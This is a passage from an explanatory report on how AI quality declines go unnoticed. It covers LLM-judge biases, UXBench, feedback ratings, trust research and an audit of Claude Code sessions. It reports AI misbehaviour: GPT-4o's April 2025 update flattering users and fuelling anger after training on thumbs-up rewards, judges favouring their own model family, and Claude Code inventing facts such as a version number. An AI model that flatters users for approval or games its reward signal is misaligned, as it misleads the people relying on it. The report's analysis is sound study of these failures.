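The developers reported how long each task took. Although they misjudged how the tools affected their time, recording the length of a task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers also had screen recordings and labelled 143 hours of them in detail. The main limit is the setting, because the developers were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards. The tools are also nearly two years old now. Newcomers to a project, or people writing a small program from scratch, might have saved time even with those tools.

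METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten developers from the first trial and 4% less among 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no change. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those in the trial said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. AI would probably have saved the most time on these tasks, so the true savings are likely to be larger. It had also become harder to measure how long developers spent on a task, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An agent that runs for an hour may take up five minutes of the developer's time or the whole hour.

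METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Its other attempts to measure the savings rely on estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR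 regards as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot study, compared two models by the human time needed to reach the same result, so no one had to work without AI. Participants all had to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only this one task.

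## What automated judges, ratings and A/B tests fail to register

Timing people at work, as METR did, is too slow and expensive to repeat for every change to a product. Companies mostly rely on four cheaper substitutes for the user's own verdict:

| Substitute | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | A model reads the request and reply, then grades the reply or picks the better of two | Whether the reply worked for the person who asked |
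| Thumbs button | The user clicks thumbs up or down under a reply | Everyone who doesn't click, and whatever users find out later |
| Side-by-side vote | A person sees two replies to one request and picks one | Whether either is good enough, and the rest of the session |
| A/B test | The company compares the behaviour of users who have the old and new versions | Anything the company doesn't measure or that happens after the test |

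The first reply the bookkeeper received, which replaced her errors with "Not found", could have passed all four checks. An automated judge without her workbook can't tell that the prices are still missing. She didn't click a rating. In a vote, she would have chosen between two formulas before trying either. In an A/B test, her four turns might have counted as a sign of interest.

### What LLM judges favour

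A judge's bias does little harm to a comparison between two versions of a model if it affects both equally. For example, if a judge gives longer replies higher scores and both versions write at the same length, the bias cancels out. But the bias can hide a decline when an update changes the replies in a way the judge favours, such as by making them longer.

Recent measurements of length bias seem to contradict each other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On pairs of ordinary replies, they correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice and found almost no relationship. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs in which one reply was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and neither deserved to win. Both studies included the same five models:

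| Judge | Ordinary pairs: correlation of length with choice | Expanded pairs: longer reply chosen minus shorter reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −12 points |

The two columns measure different things. Ordinary replies differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, which makes them closer to what happens when an update makes a model wordier. Soumik used only 50 such pairs, so the two small negative figures could be due to chance.

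Formatting had a larger effect. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly favoured replies with headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted reply 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A model that started adding bullet points to every reply would therefore raise its ratings from these judges much more than its ratings from readers.

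Some judges also favour a reply because of where it appears. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older open-weight model families compare each pair of replies in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Newer judges are often much better. Norman and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the first reply, and the gap from 50% ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so a company that checked its judge only by running it twice would have missed this bias.

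The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This removes the advantage of position but also discards evidence. If the verdict reverses on more than half of the pairs, only the remaining pairs can show a real difference between two versions.

Judges can also favour their own model family. In the UXBench study, Hong and colleagues had two judges choose between replies from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the same 500 requests. GPT-5.1 won 80.6% of the comparisons when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and Gemini won 83.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually chose other models' replies over Claude's.

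A judge that favours its own family may be right about which replies are better. To allow for this, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's replies. On average, a family's replies got 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges (range 3.4 to 8.4). The simpler method, which compares one judge's support for its own family with its support for others, had made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's the worst. Familiarity may explain much of the remaining preference. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

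Newer models show the same tendency. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards models from their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names offers little protection. Family preference matters most to a company choosing between suppliers, because two versions of one model would usually both benefit from it.

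Companies often justify a judge by how often it agrees with people, which can make it look more skilled than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of Norman and colleagues' judges on a common test of preferences, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance can't explain all of it, because 84.9% agreement with a chance level of one half gives a kappa of about 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, since the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called equal. Good results on one test also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on that test and twentieth on one with objectively correct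 answers.

### Judges and disliked replies in UXBench

UXBench (June 2026) checks judges against the reactions of real users. Hong and colleagues drew its 7,400 cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a widely used Chinese assistant, whose users had agreed to share them. It has three tasks:

- In UX Judge, a model reads 2,000 replies, half of which users liked and half of which they disliked, and predicts the reaction.
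- In UX Eval, a model writes new replies to the 4,900 requests whose original replies had disappointed users.
- In UX Recovery, a model answers 500 users who have just complained.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 26 models at predicting users' reactions, but it recognised 89.1% of the replies that users liked and only 61.5% of those they disliked. All 26 models erred towards predicting that users would like a reply. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the liked replies and 11.6% of the disliked ones, because it predicted that users would like nearly every reply.

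Such leniency shrinks a decline in the score. Suppose a share *s* of replies satisfy users, and the judge passes a share *g* of the satisfying replies and fails a share *h* of the others. The score the company sees is

$$g\,s+(1-h)(1-s)$$

and when *s* changes by $\Delta s$, the score changes by

$$(g+h-1)\,\Delta s$$

For Claude Opus 4.7, *g* + *h* − 1 is about 0.51, so if the share of satisfying replies fell by ten points, the score would fall by about five. For DeepSeek V3, it would fall by about one, a drop most tests are too small to detect. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting every kind of bad reply. If an update mainly causes the kinds the judge misses, the score may not fall at all.

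An update that made replies wordier could raise an automated judge's score while annoying users. Three of Soumik's five judges gave padded replies higher scores, but verbosity was the most common problem among 1,000 disliked replies in UXBench, at 34.3%. Unfinished tasks accounted for 24.8%, misread intentions for 11.5% and factual errors for 11.0%.

Predicting these reactions is hard for people too. Three experienced call-centre workers each judged 50 cases and were right 66% to 74% of the time, slightly less often than Claude. But they were less lenient, recognising 72% to 76% of the disliked replies. More reasoning effort raised Claude's recognition of disliked replies from 50.3% to 61.5%. Detailed scoring guides lowered recognition. With guides from three established benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 recognised at most 42.4% of the disliked replies.

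For the other two tasks, Hong and colleagues trained their own grader on about 17,000 liked and disliked replies from a later month. It recognised 82.1% of liked replies and 72.4% of disliked ones. By its estimates, the general improvement from version to version extends to other model families and mostly to complaints as well:

| Update | Satisfying replies to hard requests | Satisfying replies to complaints |
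|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 37.1% to 30.8% | 7.4% to 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 37.9% to 44.3% | 9.4% to 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 44.3% to 44.5% | 12.8% to 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 41.2% to 49.7% | 7.0% to 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.0 Flash | 36.1% to 52.7% | 4.6% to 12.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 to 2.0 Pro | 36.8% to 48.7% | 6.8% to 10.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 50.3% to 52.3% | 11.2% to 11.4% |
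| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | 53.0% to 56.6% | 10.4% to 11.2% |

GPT-5.2 remains the only clear step backwards. The changes of a point or two in the last column are too small to interpret with 500 complaints. Across the 16 models, newer ones tended to give better replies, but the correlation was moderate (0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85).

Every figure in that table depends on the grader, and most of the researchers belong to Tencent's Yuanbao team, which makes the assistant. They built the grader on Hunyuan 3, one of Tencent's models. The grader doesn't seem to have favoured the Hunyuan family, since Hunyuan 3 came only tenth of 26 on the hard requests. In a blind check, five people compared 30 pairs of replies and, 83.3% of the time, preferred the one the grader had marked as good.

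A grader trained on users' likes will also reward whatever gets likes, whether or not it helps users. Hong and colleagues read replies that the grader had scored differently and found that the opening sentence made a large difference. A direct "You are right" scored higher than a formal thank-you for the correction. Users may well prefer the direct reply, but agreeing with them is also an easy way to get a like.

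### Few clicks and many repeated requests

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who asked, but very few people give them. In a sample of 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes but 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 reworded ones and 199 complaints in words.

With so few clicks, a change is hard to notice. If dislikes rose by a fifth in the next 40,000 sessions, from 65 to 78, the difference would be about as large as ordinary chance variation. A 5% rise in repeated requests would be about 500 more, several times what chance would produce if each repeat were independent. Repeats aren't fully independent, because one frustrated user can repeat a request many times.

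A repeated request is also more ambiguous than a dislike, since someone who asks twice for a birthday poem may want a second poem. Hong and colleagues found repeats by comparing the wording of successive messages and had a language model check them, but this method can't show why the person asked again. The lack of a reaction is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not bother to copy a reply, and that some replies draw more reactions than others regardless of quality.

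The share of feedback clicks that are thumbs up can stay the same while quality falls. Suppose 80% of a million replies satisfy users, who click thumbs up on 0.5% of the replies that satisfy them and thumbs down on 1% of those that don't. The company gets 4,000 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down, or 67% positive. In the next million replies, only 75% satisfy users, but dissatisfied users have grown tired of clicking and do so only 0.75% of the time. The company now gets 3,750 thumbs up and 1,875 thumbs down, which is still 67% positive.

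Users give feedback more often in their follow-up messages than through ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model detected positive or negative sentiment in the follow-up messages to about 8% of turns, and most of it was negative. The model's labels matched human labels 75% of the time. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the second (a correlation of 0.15).

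A user's frustrated message can have causes other than a bad reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two, badly written requests and refusals, and treats such feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy for training models. Nam and colleagues add that a developer can be annoyed by a correct reply or pleased with one with a subtle mistake.

### Votes and A/B tests

A side-by-side vote avoids the problem of missing responses because every participant answers. Voters can also notice an awkward tone or missed point that an automated judge would let through. But a vote only ranks two replies, so one version still wins even if both have become too wordy. Hong and colleagues add that real users normally see one reply at a time, so a difference that decides a vote may not affect how people use the product.

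Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who has described a quarrel with a friend has a stake in the answer. A stranger comparing the replies has no such stake, but can't judge whether a reply fits the asker's situation.

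In an A/B test, people do their own tasks, but the test can only show differences in the behaviour the company compares. The company can easily count thumbs up or down, votes and visits within a few days. It usually has no data on whether a user's formula still works next month or whether a conversation led to a bad decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, all of these signals favoured an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decisions in unusual detail.

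The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals are used to score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

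OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and predicted ratings have the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the main reward has only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favours flattery even though the main reward still ranks the honest reply higher.

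Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy.

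OpenAI gave the measurements more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update on April 24 and 25. The model then flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

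The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that one version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because its users came back more often, while the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's own account mentions usage patterns among its A/B measures but doesn't say that return visits decided which version won.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, then used thumbs up as one sign that the model was better. A model that had learned to please people without helping them would have passed that check. OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

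When Anthropic's products got worse in 2025 and 2026, its evaluations missed the faults but users complained. In the case discussed here, users' ratings also looked good, so collecting more of them would not have solved the problem. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias if people rate flattering answers more highly. User feedback did help expose the problem after the full release, which suggests that what users report can be more informative than their combined ratings.

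Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He thinks its training grew more complex faster than its tests did, and that engineers naturally trust what they can measure. He also suggests that the update may have been better for most tasks and bad only for personal reflection and debate, which OpenAI's account leaves open. If so, the A/B test could have measured the average effect correctly while missing serious harm in a minority of conversations. OpenAI has published no results by type of conversation that would settle this.

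### Approval now and benefit later

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). In Fortune, Vox writer Kelsey Piper compared the episode to New Coke. Coca-Cola's 1985 recipe won taste tests where people took a few sips, but customers rejected it once it replaced the drink they were used to.

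Two studies from 2026 offer better evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that endorsed their actions or one that didn't.

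People who talked to the endorsing model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The endorsing model would therefore have won an A/B test that measured ratings and return visits. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

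The harm to users is less certain than their approval of the model's answers. The two experiments with imagined conflicts used cases where an online community had agreed the person was wrong, so endorsement was probably bad advice. In the 800 real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the chat and did not check weeks later whether anyone had made up with the other person. The study had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the difference between the two models' effects may come from one model's disapproval.

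In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated during ordinary use, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might support a user's conviction that someone is persecuting them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

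Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some of the latter had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it. This contrast suggests that ratings reflect harm only if users have noticed it by the time they rate. The contrast is partly a result of the method, though, because the classifier often identified the second kind of harm from the user's expression of regret.

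Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use, so they would barely affect an average rating. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. They tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies are better, and it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged harmful replies. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore be a worse guide than the more carefully designed signals companies use in training.

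Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean Claude got worse. One of their explanations is that as models improved, fewer people clicked thumbs down over simple failures, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

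## How users form trust, and when they misjudge a decline

A company can average over millions of conversations, but each user judges the model by their own. If a share *f* of requests fail, independently of each other, the chance that someone who sends *n* requests meets at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a model fails on 2% of requests, a user who sends 80 requests has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.98⁸⁰) of seeing at least one failure. Most regular users will therefore have seen the model fail at least once.

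| Failure rate | No failure in 80 requests | At least one | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% | 22% |
| 3% | 9% | 91% | 43% |

When the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the average success rate falls by only one point, which a 1,000-item test would often miss, but the share of users who encounter three or more failures doubles. Real failures often cluster among certain users, as they did with Anthropic's sticky routing, so fewer users encounter any failure than the table suggests.

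### How one failure can cancel a dozen successes

Losing trust after a few failures can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a correct formula saves the bookkeeper five minutes, and a wrong one that she doesn't notice costs her an hour. One failure then cancels twelve successes. If a success gains *g* and a failure loses *l*, relying on the model without checking pays only when its chance of being right is above

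$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

which for her is 60/65, or about 92%. At 95% accuracy she gains 1.75 minutes per formula on average, and at 90% she loses 1.5. A five-point fall is enough to make ignoring the assistant the better choice.

People also react more strongly than this arithmetic justifies. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

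Trust also depends on the kind of mistake. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets on a screen. Some aids missed targets that anyone could see, and others erred only on difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and overruled it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they did worse overall. This suggests that a miscounted list can reduce trust in a language model more than a subtle legal error, because users can see the miscount.

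Users are slow to trust an AI again after it makes confident mistakes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed people an AI's stated confidence in its answers and had them bet on whether the answers were right. A few confident wrong answers reduced people's trust and their winnings, and trust recovered very slowly after the stated confidence became accurate again.

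Trust probably recovers even more slowly in ordinary use than in a betting game, where participants keep seeing the AI's answers. A bookkeeper who has stopped asking the assistant for formulas never sees it get one right, so she may not find out even if the company fixes the fault completely.

These experiments used forecasts, targets and quiz answers. None measured how many good replies a chat user needs before trusting the model again, and that number surely depends on how much harm the failure caused.

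### Better models that make the pair worse

An update can also hurt users by making what they have learned about a system out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

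To test the idea, the researchers built a game in which workers hired online decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They assigned the true answers at random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares. For each object, a player either accepted Marvin's advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or worked out the answer for certain and earned nothing.

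Marvin was 80% accurate at first. At these rates, accepting everything earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept the same error rule. For a second group, it failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, and for a third, it made new errors.

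The third group did worse than it would have with no update, even though its version of Marvin had become more accurate. Players had to learn the new rule from scratch and lost money while they did. An update that introduced no new errors improved performance.

A hypothetical example with the same payments shows how large the loss can be. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 of every 100 objects, all of them blue squares, and a player has learned to accept its answers on everything else. She earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. An update then makes Marvin perfect on blue squares but wrong about 15 of the other 80 objects. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but if she still accepts its answers on everything except blue squares, she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 cents, or 20 cents.

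Players' performance in the game eventually stabilised because they saw the result of every decision, so the damage was temporary. Users of a language model often get no such feedback, so they could take much longer to relearn when to trust it. But a language model's errors seldom follow a rule as neat as "blue squares". Its users may never have known exactly when to trust it, in which case an update makes less of their knowledge outdated.

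Bansal and colleagues measure how much of the old version's success an update preserves. If $A(x,h)$ is 1 when version *h* is right about input *x* and 0 when it is wrong, the compatibility score of a new version $h_2$ with an old version $h_1$ is

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\sum_x A(x,h_1)\,A(x,h_2)}{\sum_x A(x,h_1)}$$

*C* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, so 1 − *C* is the share that the new version gets wrong, called negative flips. An update that keeps 700 of 800 correct answers scores 0.875, no matter how many other questions it newly gets right.

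The score counts all of the old version's correct answers equally. Under a stricter definition, an update is compatible with a particular user if it stays right wherever the old version was right and that user had learned to trust it. The same update can therefore be harmless to one user and disruptive to another. A benchmark can't measure this kind of compatibility without data on what each user trusts.

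Ordinary training does not protect compatibility, which is the share of cases the earlier version got right that the new version also gets right. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 records and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. More data always improved the predictions, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for one of the hospital classifiers, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier one had got right.

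They then added a training penalty for errors on items the old version had got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, and a heavy one reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting compatibility to each user, which is meant to achieve the same compatibility with less loss of accuracy.

The size of the penalty should depend on how much worse a new error is than an old one. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the two are far from equal, using the example of a photo collection with automatic tags. A new model may tag everyone's photos better on average, but that is little comfort to someone whose familiar search for a picture stops working. If the errors keep moving to different photos, the user stops trusting the search.

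The method keeps an old label unless the new one is more probable by a factor that reflects the harm of a new error relative to the benefit of a correction. If a new error does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, the new label must be more than ten times as probable as the old one. On image benchmarks, the method introduced far fewer negative flips. The ratio is an assumption, because the researchers did not test whether people dislike new errors that much more than they value corrections.

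### Complaints without a decline

Users who have learned what to expect from a model are well placed to notice when it changes, but chance alone will convince some of them that it has changed when it hasn't. Suppose a million people each send 80 requests a month to a model whose failure rate stays at 2%. About 43,000 of them will have no failures one month and three or more the next, so to them the product will seem to have gone from flawless to unreliable. Another 43,000 will have the opposite experience, but they have much less reason to post about it.

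People also give a model harder work once they trust it. If it succeeds on 95% of a user's easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, and hard tasks grow from 10% to 40% of the user's requests, the overall success rate falls from 91.5% to 81%. The user is right that failures have become more frequent, but wrong to conclude that the model has got worse.

Users' expectations also rise as competing products improve. One reader quoted in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) last thought Gemini was good in December 2025 and now finds Claude Code "miles ahead". Gemini could have stayed the same, or even improved, and still have disappointed someone who uses a better tool all day.

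Rumours also contribute, because a person who has read that a model is getting worse can easily blame the next bad reply on a decline, when they might otherwise have blamed bad luck or a careless prompt.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4. Users had complained for months that it was getting worse when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* in July 2023, comparing the March and June versions. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that the complaints were right.

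Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that the tests had detected a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor also tried numbers that were not prime, and concluded that the models were mostly guessing and that the direction of the guess had changed. In the programming test, the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which help a reader in a chat window but stop the reply from running if a program executes it unedited.

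Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with both prime and composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the objection does not account for the whole result. They traced part of the fall to another change in behaviour, the June version's weaker response to instructions to work step by step.

Whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its formatting matters to users mainly because the remedies differ. Either change breaks a product that runs GPT-4's code automatically, but a user can strip out formatting marks with a few lines of code and cannot restore a lost ability. Neither the test scores alone nor the original complaints were enough to determine which change had occurred.

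The poll that accompanied the Gemini complaints is much weaker evidence. Walker reports that Android Authority, a technology site, asked readers whether they felt Gemini had gotten worse in recent months, and received more than 1,200 votes by early November 2026. Over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it. Among those who used Gemini, just under 65% thought it had declined.

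A random sample of 1,200 users would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these people chose to vote, on a site that had just reported Reddit threads about Gemini becoming "dumber". If only 20% of the site's readers thought Gemini had declined, but they were seven times as likely to vote as the rest, they would cast 64% of the votes.

The question was also leading, and none of the reported answers was that Gemini had improved. "Gemini" covers several models and products, so two people who voted yes may have had different ones in mind. One reader estimated that replies had become less comprehensive by a factor of five and blamed reduced computing power. He could judge the length of the replies, but he couldn't see how much computing power Google had used. The poll shows that many of the site's readers were dissatisfied, but not whether Gemini had become worse.

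### An outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

Some users keep records, and in spring 2026 one set of records led to the most detailed public complaint about a model so far. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents Claude Opus 4.6's analysis of logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions between January 30 and April 1, which included 234,760 tool calls. Stella Laurenzo filed the analysis as a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

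The logs record what the model did, which makes them more useful than a general impression:

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

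A programmer who edits a file without reading it is likely to break something nearby. The audit describes, for example, new code inserted between a comment and the function it explained. Interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last week or so. Each interruption means that a person was watching, saw a mistake and had to explain it, and few companies measure that effort.

The audit attributed the decline to reduced thinking. Claude Code stored the model's reasoning in the logs until early March, when Anthropic began to hide it. Each block of reasoning also carried a signature, a string of characters whose length correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971), so benvanik could estimate how long the hidden blocks were. The typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Most of the shrinkage came before the reasoning was hidden, so hiding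 it could not have caused the decline, although the audit's summary connects the two.

According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the episode, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, disputed this part of the complaint, replying that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He pointed to other changes, namely the lower default for reasoning effort in March and adaptive thinking, introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Users could override both, and he closed the complaint.

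Hours later, after a user had sent him the identifiers of five sessions, he confirmed on the forum Hacker News, under the username bcherny, that all five had run at high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and had been right on the turns where it reasoned at length. He suspected that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions said the results were still poor.

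In late April, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and gave three causes: the lower effort setting, deleted reasoning and a length limit. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms in the audit closely match these causes, though Anthropic did not verify every claim.

The dates match less well. The first confirmed change came on March 4, the second on March 26, a week before the logs end, and the third after they end. None of them can have caused the drop in the second half of February, when the model was already reading half as many files per edit. Adaptive thinking fits that date much better, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause. Either Anthropic's account is incomplete or something else changed in February, possibly the work the model was given.

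The audit can't settle this, because the user's workload changed along with the model. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. Encouraged by the results, he increased this to five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The percentages of unread edits imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The number of files read per edit also fell while things were supposedly going well, from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 the following week, a larger drop than any that came later. Exploring unfamiliar code takes more reading than continuing existing work, so this measure can fall without any change in the model.

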